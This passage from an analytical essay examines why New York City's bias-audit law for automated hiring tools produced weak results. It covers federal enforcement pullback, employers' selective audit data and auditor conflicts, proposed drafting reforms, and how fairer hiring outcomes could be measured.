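Federal agencies have become less likely to act on adverse impact. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority. The EEOC then moved to close, by the end of that September, its pending complaints based only on unequal effects. The 2026 legal opinion against the 1978 guidelines and the vote to rescind them continued this policy. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make legislators and companies unsure how long the law will last.

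Applicants can still sue under Title VII, and state and city laws against discrimination remain, but applicants will have to do more of the investigating themselves. A federal agency can demand an employer's records before deciding whether to bring a case, while a rejected applicant usually starts with only a rejection letter.

Compliance with New York City's law could now rise or fall. Employers that hid low ratios because they feared the EEOC have less to fear from publishing them, but those that tested their tools mainly to avoid trouble with the agency have less reason to test.

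### Did the mandate fail, or only this version of it?

New York's experience gives critics of mandatory audits plenty of support. Employers bought audits based on random numbers, posted results that largely described other companies, and renewed reports without new data. A firm that has met its legal duty this way may feel less need to examine its own hiring. The law also created a market for auditors who depend on the companies they assess, and those companies had little reason to want unfavourable results.

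The failures are usually blamed on a law that was badly written and hardly enforced, and many of them can be traced to particular rules. Employers could exempt themselves because whether the law applied depended on how much weight they gave a tool's score. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, whatever the employer says about its use. The rules required auditors to report on the median. Gerchick and colleagues would have them report gaps across the whole range of scores and include results for applicants of unknown sex or race. They would also require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, which would make a missing audit much easier to notice.

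Even if the law were better drafted, applicants would still leave questions about race blank, and a single employer might have too few applicants to test the tool for each job. A stricter law could make some problems worse. If an employer had to stop using its tool when a ratio fell below 0.8, it would have more reason to choose favourable data, and an auditor who wanted to be hired again would have more reason to allow this. A law with a pass mark would therefore also need rules on which data to use and someone to check the auditors' work.

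Some employers responded to the law by giving up their tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that others had avoided them even without enforcement. This shows that a weak law can still change what companies do. The change may not have helped applicants, because the recruiters who replaced the software could be more biased, and the law does not require audits of them.

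The reply explains more convincingly than the objection why this law produced so little, but its claim about what a better law would do is still a prediction. None of these studies measured whether hiring in New York became fairer after July 2023, and null compliance makes this hard to measure. The city could make such a study possible by requiring the same employers to submit results for each job every year, including the years before they changed a tool. Researchers could then see whether the gaps shrank, and whether they shrank more at employers the city had inspected.
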